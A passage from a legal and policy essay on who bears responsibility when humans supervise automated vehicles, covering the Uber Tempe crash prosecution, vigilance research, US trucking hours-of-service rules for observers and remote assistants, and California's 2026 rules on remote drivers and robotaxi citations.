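The plea binds no other court. Precedent comes mainly from appeal courts that rule on a disputed point of law and give reasons. A judge who accepts a guilty plea checks that the defendant understands it and that some facts support it, but does not have to decide whether a safety driver is a driver. Arizona also bars direct appeals from convictions based on plea agreements, except in capital cases, so the question could not reach an appeal court by that route. Uber's civil settlement removed another opportunity for a ruling, as Fortune (2018) pointed out. Prosecutors elsewhere can cite the case as little more than an example of what a county attorney was willing to charge.

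### Can people do this job?

Because the law uses the standard of a "reasonable person in the situation," people's ability to stay attentive while monitoring is legally relevant. If most people in that seat would stop paying attention, it is harder to call one person's inattention a gross deviation from that standard.

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. People watched a blank dial whose pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour,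 about 26% in the second, and 28% in the last half-hour of the two-hour session. Mackworth also found that alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented the decline, but Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving.

The clock test shows what happens when people try to watch something dull, but it gives them no automation to trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh added automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simulated flight task, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with faults in the engine gauges. They had to catch any faults the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant at about 88% or 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught only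 about 33% of the automation's failures, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability.

This seems to match what Uber's operators experienced. They told Wired that concentrating was easier in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. The car had prompted Vasquez to take over once that night, more than 19 minutes before the crash, and she did so within three seconds. But the experiment also helps the prosecution, because participants caught nearly all the failures when they had only the gauges to monitor. The problem arose when they had other things to do. That counts against an operator who chose to watch television, and against an employer that gave her a tablet and a stream of messages.

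Driving studies have found similar effects. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to those they detected. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash happened.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system in real cars. Each driver followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, until it moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the system would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers who were given reminders to pay attention or explanations of the system's limits, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object, expecting the car to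 deal with it. An operator can therefore look at the road and still wait too long, which somewhat weakens the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the Uber crash or made it less severe.

None of these experiments reproduces what Vasquez did. Their participants missed things while trying to watch, whereas she repeatedly looked elsewhere. The NTSB connects the two by calling her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Better evidence for the connection comes from workplaces. Wired reported that in 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

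Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB contradicted itself. It accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation, but named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as only a contributing factor. Green thinks the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful laps of the route. That goes too far, because a fall in the rate at which people detect hazards doesn't show that any particular person had to miss this one, or had to look down for five seconds. He also complains, on his site Visual Expert, that the police ignored the evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers when they reconstructed the crash. This complaint is stronger, because the police had to judge how an operator would have responded, and comparing an operator with someone actively driving sets too high a standard.

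### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that people can be blamed for what an automated system did even when they had only limited control over it. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, they protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which people had to make sense of a complicated system as it was failing.

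Much of what Uber did fits her description. It delayed its own system's emergency braking, disabled the Volvo's, removed the second operator, and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching. Each choice made safety depend more on the operator's attention. Three days after the crash, Uber representatives told investigators that their system had recognised Herzberg but had done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. An Uber employee later phoned the police to warn them that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and described the company as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

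The counterargument is that Vasquez accepted a defined, paid duty and then broke it. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians, and she told the NTSB that operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber displayed posters against using phones and treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired or impaired. She also had more control than the people in Elish's examples, because she only had to see a person in the road and press the brake, not diagnose a fault or understand the software. Flavio Beltran, an operator Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph while on duty, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers.

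This reply is convincing if she was watching television, because a person who cannot stay alert for hours may still be able to leave a phone alone, and the law can fairly require that. It is much weaker if she was reading work messages, because Uber would then have assigned her both the duty to watch the road and the distraction. The dispute over the two phones was therefore probably the most important factual question in the case, and the plea left it unresolved.

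Even on the facts least favourable to Vasquez, her breach explains why she was charged but not why she was the only one. An employee can have a paid duty to watch while the employer has a duty to make watching feasible, just as the Florida jury in *Benavides* could blame both the driver and Tesla. Uber showed after the crash that it could do more. It put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

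Elish's description also fits the criminal case better than the civil one, because responsibility for compensation could pass from the employee to the company, while punishment did not. Ten days after the crash, Uber agreed to pay Herzberg's husband and daughter a sum the daughter said was in the low millions, and it later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. When the daughter sued the state of Arizona, the state argued that Uber was vicariously liable for its employee, but the case was dismissed.

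## Truck drivers' hours when the truck drives itself

After the Tempe crash, Uber chose to limit its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. Truck drivers in the United States have legal limits on their hours. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes and enforces these hours-of-service rules for trucks and buses in interstate commerce to keep tired people from driving.

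### Driving time and on-duty time

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, defines driving time as "all time spent at the driving controls of a commercial motor vehicle in operation". The definition doesn't require the driver to touch the controls. A driver who sits in a traffic jam or uses cruise control on the highway still records that time as driving.

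On-duty time is broader. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it starts when a driver "begins to work or is required to be in readiness to work" and ends when the carrier relieves the driver of work and all responsibility for it. It includes waiting for a dispatcher, inspecting the truck, and all other time in or on a truck, with three exceptions: resting in a parked vehicle, resting in the sleeper berth (the bunk behind the seats), and riding for up to three hours in the passenger seat of a moving truck. The passenger-seat exception applies only immediately before or after at least seven consecutive hours in the berth. It lets two drivers who take turns complete the required ten hours of rest without stopping the truck.

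FMCSA has published guidance on drivers who work other equipment from the cab. A driver who sits at the driving controls and can drive while working the equipment must record the time as driving. A driver who cannot do both at once may record it as on duty but not driving. The classification therefore depends mainly on where the driver sits, and also on whether they could drive from there at that moment, regardless of how hard they are working.

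*Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, a section of the Code, requires truck drivers to take ten consecutive hours off duty before a shift and forbids them from driving more than 14 hours after it starts. Within those 14 hours, they may drive for up to 11. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) also requires a 30-minute break from driving after eight hours of driving. Drivers may not drive once they have been on duty for 60 hours in seven days, or 70 in eight.

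These limits restrict only driving. A driver who has reached the 14th hour may go on unloading or doing paperwork but may not drive. Watching an automated truck is therefore capped at 11 hours a day if it counts as driving, but has no daily cap if it counts only as being on duty.

### The observer in Aurora's trucks

The self-driving truck company Aurora Innovation launched driverless deliveries in Texas on 27 April 2025, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*. An observer rode in the back of the cab on trips where Aurora expected bad weather, which its system could not yet handle. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch to manual driving and finish the trip.

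PACCAR, which makes the Peterbilt trucks that Aurora was using, then asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), called this unnecessary for safety but agreed to it, and moved the observer from the back seat to the front. "This observer will not operate the vehicle," he wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*. Aurora's automated driving system (ADS) would remain responsible for every driving task, including pulling over.

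In engineering terms he was probably right, because J3016 treats the person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 vehicle as a passenger. But the definition of driving time doesn't depend on who operates the vehicle. The observer sat at the driving controls of a truck in operation, so on an ordinary reading every hour in the front seat was driving time. Hours in the back seat were not driving time, even though the observer did nearly the same work there.

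FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019) makes this less certain. This early request for comments changed no rules, but it gave the agency's preliminary view of how to record hours. Time "at the controls" of an automated truck, whether in the driver's seat or remotely, would count as driving time. Time spent working without responsibility for taking control would count as on-duty time but not driving time. Aurora's observer fits both descriptions. Aurora could also argue that the software was the driver and the observer merely an employee on board, because FMCSA planned to read "driver" as including an automated system.

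The argument for driving time still seems stronger. A request for comments cannot amend a regulation, and the regulation refers to where a person is. PACCAR also presumably wanted someone in that seat because the person might do something useful there. Neither FMCSA nor a court appears to have ruled on the point.

Aurora's route ran between Dallas and Houston, entirely within Texas. Federal limits still apply when the load is part of a longer journey between states. A load that stays within Texas comes under Texas law, which allows 12 hours of driving.

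### One 12-hour run

Suppose an automated truck carries an interstate load for 12 hours without stopping, and a person who has just had ten hours off starts work as it leaves. The federal rules would probably treat that person as follows, depending on where they spend the run.

| Position | Likely record | Within the limits? | Driving allowed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | 12 hours driving | No, one hour over | None before ten hours of rest |
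| Rear seat, working | 12 hours on duty, not driving | Yes | Up to 2 hours |
| Sleeper berth, resting | 12 hours of rest | Yes | Up to 11 hours |
| Remote desk, able to drive the truck | 12 hours driving | No, one hour over | None before ten hours of rest |
| Remote desk, able only to advise | Unsettled | No federal limit clearly applies | Up to 2 hours, if also a truck driver |

The person in the driver's seat could make the 12-hour run lawful by spending one hour in the passenger seat. This would cut driving time to 11 hours and provide the required interruption, which can consist of other work. The truck would be no safer, since nobody would be at the controls for that hour.

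The observer in the rear seat can lawfully watch all day, but the 14-hour limit applies if the observer has to take over driving. If a storm stopped the truck ten hours into the run, the observer could drive for at most four hours.

A trucking company gains most from automation if the person in the truck can sleep while it drives itself. In a 2019 notice, FMCSA suggested that someone in the berth of an automated truck could record that time as a member of a two-driver team does. One employee could then sleep while the truck drove for 12 hours and drive it for the next 11, keeping it on the road for most of a day. This works only if the employee is resting. An employee who is expected to get up and respond to alarms would seem to be "in readiness to work" and therefore on duty, and FMCSA's notice doesn't address someone who is on call in the berth.

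### Remote drivers and remote assistants

In a second request for comments, *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), FMCSA repeated its position that the driver rules should apply to remote drivers "who are able to take control" of an automated truck on a public road. Those rules cover hours, commercial licences, drug and alcohol testing, medical fitness and distraction. Under this wording, a remote driver who could take control but only watches for 12 hours would exceed the hours limit. The 2019 notice was narrower because it referred to a person "operating" the truck remotely, so a remote driver could still argue that watching alone doesn't count as operating.

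FMCSA left open which rules should apply to remote assistants, who advise a truck's software but don't drive. It asked how far the driver rules should apply to an assistant who is not expected to take control, and whether to limit assistants' hours or the number of trucks each one handles.

Aurora's assistants do this work in 12-hour shifts. In February, Interiano (2026) answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about them in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. They work day or night shifts at sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, alternating between four days a week (48 hours) and three (36 hours). They must leave their workstations during lunch and other breaks. Aurora trains them to manage fatigue, lets them take time off for it, and restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room.

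According to Interiano, these assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. They respond when a truck sends a request for help, for example at an unusual road closure, and the software follows their advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The assistants are therefore what Koopman calls deciders, who need not watch between requests, and they fall outside FMCSA's category of remote drivers.

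Aurora's shifts might be lawful even if FMCSA counted the time as driving. Each shift fits inside the 14-hour window and leaves 12 hours for rest, and the weekly total is below 60 hours. Breaks would have to add up to at least an hour to keep driving time within the 11-hour limit, and Interiano does not give their length. Other driver rules would probably require bigger changes from Aurora. It requires its assistants to have only an ordinary driving licence, while truck drivers need a commercial one. It tests assistants for drugs and alcohol when they apply and when a manager has reasonable suspicion, but truck drivers must also take random tests.

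FMCSA could limit assistants' hours without calling them drivers. The statute it relies on allows limits on the hours of a motor carrier's "employees". In *United States v. American Trucking Associations* (1940), the Supreme Court confined that power to employees whose work affects the safety of operation. Aurora could reply that its trucks remain safe when no assistant responds. If it carries out the plan Axios describes, to charge trucking companies by the mile for using its system, it could also argue that the assistants work for a technology supplier instead of a motor carrier.

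### Pronto.ai's request for longer hours

In 2020 the company Pronto.ai asked FMCSA to let drivers who used its driver-assistance system, Copilot, work longer, driving for up to 13 hours within a 15-hour window. These people were clearly still driving. FreightWaves' *Pronto AI seeks hours-of-service exemption for Copilot drivers* reports that Copilot was a Level 2 system and that Pronto promised the driver would be "hands on" and in complete control. Pronto argued that driving with Copilot was less tiring.

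Pronto offered several safeguards along with the assistance system. Cameras would detect drowsy or distracted drivers and alert them and their employers, and drivers would have a full day of training. If a driver stopped responding, a feature called "Safe Landing" would try to stop the truck gradually. FMCSA received more than 300 comments, and 294 opposed the request. The opponents included the Teamsters union, the California Highway Patrol and the Truckload Carriers Association, an industry group. Some objected that no agreed safety measures existed for such systems, and some objected that Pronto's customers would gain an unfair advantage.

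FMCSA can grant an exemption only if it would likely be at least as safe as the ordinary rule. In its refusal, *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), which has the same title as the rule on breaks, the agency wrote that the idea of a lighter workload "appears reasonable on the surface". But neither Pronto nor its supporters had supplied data on how the technology affected fatigue and alertness. The agency left room for a later applicant to make the workload argument with better evidence. An FMCSA official quoted in FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations* anticipated requests from carriers whose trucks share the driving with a human.

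FMCSA has commissioned a simulator study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to help it judge such requests. *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications* (2024) sets out the design. About 80 licensed commercial drivers will each spend a 16-hour duty period in one of four arrangements:

- a driver who shares one truck with an ADS
- a driver in a lead truck with an automated truck following
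- a driver and a remote assistant who share responsibility for one truck
- a remote driver who takes turns with an ADS

In most of these arrangements, the human and the machine swap control every one or two hours. The researchers will record driving errors, track where participants look, and give them short reaction tests between drives. They will compare early hours, hours within the current limits, and hours beyond them.

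The study design treats remote assistants as "on duty/driving" while they monitor a truck. This goes further than the 2023 notice, but it is an assumption made for an experiment and is not legally binding. The short blocks also limit what the study can show about Aurora's observer. A driver who alternates between driving and resting, and who may go to the berth while the software drives, has a more varied day than someone who watches a truck for 12 hours. In November 2025 FMCSA's privacy assessment, *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving Systems Team Driving Applications (ADS-Teams)* (2025), still described the sessions as planned, and the agency does not appear to have published results.

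### The promised federal rule

Congress could settle some of these questions before FMCSA does. Representative Fong's *AMERICA DRIVES Act*, a bill introduced in July 2025, would let Level 4 and 5 trucks cross state lines without a driver on board or a remote driver. It would give the Department of Transportation, which includes FMCSA, until 30 September 2027 to revise the trucking rules. Hours limits, drug tests and licensing would not apply to an automated system, or to a truck driving itself "without a human driver on board".

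The bill would not clearly settle the status of Aurora's observer, because it doesn't say whether a person who sits at the wheel and leaves the driving to the software is a "human driver". It is clearer about remote staff. It defines a remote driver exactly as FMCSA did in 2023, as someone outside the driving position who "is able to operate the vehicle". Its definition of remote assistance is slightly looser than FMCSA's. FMCSA's covers situations that the automated system "cannot manage", while the bill's covers those where help "could provide clarity", so an assistant could advise a truck more often without becoming its driver. The bill would also forbid regulations that "unduly" burden companies with automated trucks, and those companies could use that ban to challenge a strict limit on monitoring time.

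On 3 September 2026 the department released *America Leads* (2026), its strategy for automated vehicles up to 2030. Lockridge (2026) explains in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that the strategy changes no regulations. But the department plans to issue voluntary guidance on remote assistance and remote operation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it also expects human-driven and automated vehicles to share the roads for a long time. Many trucks will therefore probably keep switching between human and automated driving.

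FMCSA had scheduled its proposed trucking rule for August 2026. *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* (Wolfe, 2026) still listed it as forthcoming in July, and Lockridge reports that the agency had not published it when the strategy came out. The proposal had apparently not appeared by 23 October, when *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the department as still "working to update" its regulations. Publishing the proposal would only open another round of comments. Lockridge's list of rules that FMCSA may amend includes licensing, drug testing and driving requirements but not hours of service, although she names hours among the questions that driverless trucks raise.

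### Should watching count as driving?

One argument for counting monitoring toward the hours limits is that the limits exist to keep drivers alert. Someone who may have to take over needs to be alert at that moment, however little they have done beforehand, and people notice less the longer they watch. FMCSA reasoned similarly in 2019 when it said that people responsible for taking control on a public road should follow the current driver rules. An inspector can also see who is in the driver's seat, whereas an observer's responsibilities depend on instructions that the company writes and can change.

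Companies have made two arguments for relief. Pronto argued that automation leaves a driver less tired, which may be true but needs evidence. FMCSA is willing to collect this kind of evidence for ordinary drivers, and in October 2026 it published plans to gather data from truckers in two trials of more flexible hours (Garner-Bunch, *Rethinking the clock*, 2026). Aurora's position supports a more radical argument, that the person's fatigue cannot cause a crash if the truck is safe without them. On that view, counting the observer's time as driving penalises caution, because the truck could lawfully run for 12 hours with nobody on board but not with one observer at the wheel throughout.

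That objection is reasonable if the truck really needs nobody, but then the company can let the person ride in another seat or sleep. If the company puts someone at the controls in case the automation or the vehicle fails, it is relying on them at least a little and needs them to be awake.

Neither existing category fits monitoring well. "Driving" allows 11 hours of watching, a limit designed for people busy driving, and "on duty, not driving" sets no limit. Uber's four-hour limit better reflected how quickly attention fades. FMCSA's 2023 questions about assistants' hours and how many trucks they handle would allow it to set a separate limit for monitoring, with shorter turns and compulsory breaks. It could do that without deciding that the person watching is the driver.

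## Remote staff who support robotaxis

The remote staff who support a robotaxi are the only people who could be driving it. On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano replied for Aurora, which runs trucks, and executives at Waymo, Tesla, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and Zoox replied in February and March. All seven wrote that software normally drives. The companies differ in how much their staff watch the vehicles and what the staff can make a vehicle do, which could affect who is liable after a crash.

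### Waymo and "passively monitoring"

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter that the company had a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any given time. He declined to disclose Waymo's staffing ratio because it was confidential, but these numbers give one assistant for about every 43 vehicles, although some of the fleet will have been parked or charging. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

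McNamara said that assistants "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" in case they need to intervene. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. The software keeps driving while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the answer arrives. An assistant usually handles the request in seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

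The denial is believable because nobody could watch 43 cars attentively. It is also useful to Waymo in court. A person who has a duty to watch and step in can breach it by doing nothing, as the safety driver Rafaela Vasquez did, but an assistant who only answers requests has little duty to breach between requests. BSI's definition of remote driving, which includes monitoring from a distance with a view to immediate intervention, would not cover such an assistant either. On McNamara's account, an assistant who receives no requests for an hour has not operated a vehicle during that hour.

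Markey had compared assistants to airline dispatchers, but McNamara rejected the comparison because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout. US airline dispatchers need a federal certificate and share legal responsibility with the captain for planning the flight, so Waymo had good reason to resist a comparison that would have invited similar rules for its assistants.

One of Waymo's tools is harder to describe as advice. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can "prompt" it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. A person who chooses when a car moves and which way its wheels point seems to be driving it. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

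McNamara also wrote that Waymo oversees its foreign assistants through "vendor partners", under "direct Waymo supervision". This could matter to an injured person, because a company is generally vicariously liable for its own employees but not for those of an independent contractor. The injured person would have to sue the contractor, or show that Waymo controlled the work closely enough to count as the employer, and McNamara's statement about direct supervision would help show that. A prosecutor would have the more basic problem of bringing a worker from the Philippines to an American court.

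### Direct control at Tesla, "only driver" at Nuro

Tesla concedes the most about remote control. In its letter, policy director Karen Steakley wrote that Tesla's remote operators may change a car's path and, as a last resort, take direct control of it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla uses direct control to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it.

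These operators are driving during those moments, and Steakley warned that Tesla removes staff for "drowsy or fatigued driving". Admitting this gives Tesla a way to recover its cars, and the limits let it argue that anyone not using direct control is only assisting. Tesla's safeguards resemble rules for drivers. Operators must have held a US licence for at least three years, and they take random drug and alcohol tests. Tesla denies that operators watch cars between requests. They monitor a queue of help requests, and Tesla's software decides which car they connect to.

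Nuro takes the opposite position. James Owens, its chief legal officer, called Nuro's software "the only driver and operator of the vehicle at all times" in driverless mode. State traffic laws use the words "driver" and "operator", so this reads as a claim about legal status. Nuro operates in California, Texas and Nevada, but the claim fits only Texas law, under which the automated driving system (ADS) is the operator. Under California and Nevada law, the operator is the person who engaged the technology. Owens also referred to assistants "who supervise vehicles". An injured person's lawyer would quote that phrase against the company, because supervising implies a duty to notice problems.

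Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, made a similar slip when he wrote that the company's remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and then that its members are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. The two statements are compatible if the team tracks only where the cars are and whether they are working, but a court might want to know whether anyone was supposed to notice a car driving badly.

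Motional told Markey that it has no "remote assistance operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Avoiding the word "operator" seems to gain Motional very little, because it is unlikely to settle anyone's legal status, just as Uber's use of the word did not settle Vasquez's.

### California's five roles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some took effect immediately and others later. The adopted text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines five roles for people in or around an automated car. The definitions cover both testing and commercial service, but the duties below come from the testing rules.

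| Role | Whom it covers | Licence and permit | Training and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Someone who drives or physically controls the car while the ADS is not driving | Ordinary licence | Ordinary traffic law |
| Passenger | An occupant with no role in operating the car | None | None |
| Test driver | Someone in the driver's seat of a test car who must monitor the road and the system and be able to take over at once | Licence held for three years, good record, DMV permit | Company course, including defensive driving; must obey traffic law even while the ADS drives |
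| Remote driver | Someone elsewhere who does part or all of the driving in real time | Licence held for three years, good record, DMV permit | Training and certification for each driving task |
| Remote assistant | Someone elsewhere who gives the car information or advice, or alerts it to the need to stop | Valid licence, no DMV permit | Training and certification for each type of request |

A good record means no more than one recent traffic violation point, no blame for a crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. These requirements don't apply to remote assistants. The rules don't require an assistant's licence to come from a particular country, so the Philippine licences that Waymo's foreign staff hold seem to be enough.

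California still defines a passenger as someone who may summon a car or enter a destination but does not "engage the technology, monitor the vehicle, or drive or ...". The definition concerns a person's role, so a rider who happens to watch the road is still a passenger. Someone whose job is to monitor the vehicle is not a passenger, but isn't automatically a "driver" either, because that word applies only while the ADS is not driving.

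For people inside the car, the rules fill most of this gap with the test driver, whose role is largely to monitor. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that test drivers must watch the vehicle's surroundings, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the ADS handles the driving. They must also obey traffic law, whether or not the ADS is driving. A rule like this in Arizona would have made it much easier to establish Vasquez's duties.

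California has moved the other way for people outside the car. Its earlier rules defined a "remote operator" as someone who, among other things, "engages and monitors" the vehicle, but who didn't need to be able to drive it. *Express Terms*, a January draft from the California DMV, replaces that role with the remote driver, who must do some of the driving. The adopted definition does not mention monitoring. The department wrote that it had aligned the definitions of remote driver and remote assistant with SAE's J3016 after companies complained that its proposals departed from industry standards.

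Borrowing J3016's terms has left it unclear who counts as a remote driver. A remote driver is anyone who performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time, and California's definition of that task includes monitoring the road and recognising objects. Taken literally, this could cover even an assistant who tells a car what colour a traffic light is, since, as Koopman points out, identifying objects and signals is properly part of driving. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave almost nothing for the definition of a remote assistant to cover. It is more plausible that the definition covers a person who watches one car's video feed in order to intervene, because the rules give examples of remote driving, such as steering and braking, but don't limit it to them.

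The rules also require every remote assistant to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path. California's assistants can therefore intervene, but they have no personal duty to watch. The closest thing to such a duty falls on the company, which must continuously monitor the status of its driverless test cars and their communication links, though it could use software for much of this.

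### The operator who receives the ticket

Because a robotaxi's driver's seat is empty, California's Vehicle Code treats the person who causes the technology to engage as the operator. That person might be the depot worker who switches the system on in the morning, or it might be the company, because the Code counts a corporation as a "person". A passenger is not the operator, because a passenger by definition does not engage the technology. A remote assistant who answers a question while the system is running doesn't engage it either, although someone who takes direct control and then hands the car back to the software might.

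This uncertainty caused problems when police wanted to write a ticket. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) reports that in September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo that had allegedly made an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a citation and had to contact the company. A paper from the California Assembly says that in August 2023, when Cruise's robotaxis were blocking emergency crews, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead negotiated an agreement for Cruise to voluntarily halve its fleet.

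Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car appears to break traffic law while driving itself. "Manufacturer" includes a company that fits the technology to someone else's car. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what, if anything, the company must fix. The reason, as quoted in the Miami Herald, is that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

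According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer may tell the car's "remote operator" that a notice is being sent to the manufacturer. The remote worker does not receive the notice, and police do not have to find out whether the worker advised the car.

The department's stronger sanctions also apply to the company. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the department said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped such incidents.

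Other states reach a similar result by naming an operator. Texas's original 2017 law named the owner of the ADS as the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. Texas now names the ADS and generally sends the citation to the vehicle's owner or the authorised company. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that Oklahoma also makes the system responsible for traffic violations. He argues that if a remote worker in Central America gave bad advice to a car in Oklahoma and the car killed someone, nobody would be responsible.

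That goes too far, because a law about traffic violations need not stop a victim from suing the company for careless training or a defective product. But he is right that such a law makes it harder to treat the worker's mistake as bad driving.

### When an assistant approves a path

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a van blocking its lane. Its software proposes a path around the van that crosses the centre line. A remote assistant looks at the video and approves the path, and the car pulls out and hits an oncoming cyclist.

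Remote staff at some of these companies routinely approve a car's path. Samuel Wempe wrote that Motional's staff may approve a stopped car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. Nicole DuPuis wrote that May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve choices that may take a car "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". Both added that the software checks the surroundings again before the car moves and will not carry out a manoeuvre it assesses as unsafe.

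California would almost certainly treat this person as a remote assistant, because the software proposed the path and did the steering, and the human only approved the path. Shi and colleagues would also call it assisting, because the approval feeds into the car's planning and doesn't directly control the steering or brakes. In Texas the software would be the operator. If the assistant had instead moved the car with Tesla's direct control, that would be driving under any of these tests.

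The assistant may still be liable in negligence, because people other than drivers can owe a duty of care. Approving a path is an act, so the difficulty with omissions does not arise.

American courts have disagreed about a similar situation, in which a motorist waves another driver into traffic and the driver hits someone. Some have held that the motorist who waved can owe a duty to the person hit, and others that the driver alone must check the road. The case against a remote assistant looks stronger, because checking the path is the assistant's paid job and the car may not leave its lane without the assistant's approval.

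If the cyclist was already plainly visible on the screen when the assistant approved the path, the approval was careless, and the assistant's employer would probably have to pay damages. The software should also have rejected the path, so a jury could divide the fault between human error and a defective product.

If the cyclist came round a bend three seconds after the approval, the assistant did nothing wrong when giving it, and by then might have been helping another car. Unlike a driver, an assistant had no duty to keep watching until the manoeuvre was over. Here, whether the human was at fault depends on whether they are classified as a driver or an assistant. If they are an assistant, the victim has to bring a claim about the product or about how the company ran its service.

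Connection delay matters less than the time a remote assistant takes to look at the scene and answer, because that time is longer and the road can change during it. McNamara gave Waymo's typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. A car moving at 15 mph covers less than two metres in 250 milliseconds.

### Do the labels hide responsibility?

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives the most detailed criticism of the word "assistant". He makes his case with an imaginary streetcar that follows a fixed route, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights.

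At first a person on board works the pedals. If that person wrongly thinks a light is green and hits someone, they are responsible as the driver. Koopman then changes the arrangement in small steps:

- The driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed.
- Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
- Software takes over the routine decisions, while the human watches and corrects its mistakes.
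- The software learns to stop when it is unsure and display the question "Is this light green or red?"
- The human stops watching and joins a call centre that answers those questions.
- The answer goes into a machine-learning system, which almost always moves the vehicle when the human presses "go".

In the last step, the company renames the job "remote assistant" and announces that these employees advise the vehicle but do not directly control it. The technology stays the same. Koopman asks when the person stopped being responsible for running a red light, and finds no obvious answer other than the company's announcement. He argues that anyone whose advice is highly likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is in a real sense a remote driver, and should owe other road users a duty of care.

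He believes the companies' motive is to avoid negligence claims and leave victims with only the harder claim that the product was defective.

The argument is strong on responsibility but weaker on whether remote assistants are "drivers". The person's role changes at the step where they stop watching. From then on, they no longer have to notice that the vehicle is about to run a light, only to answer correctly when the vehicle requests help. Koopman recognises this difference elsewhere, when he separates supervisors from deciders. An assistant can therefore have a duty to answer carefully without taking on all of a driver's duties, and it would be unfair to blame one of Waymo's 70 assistants for a mistake by a car that never requested help.

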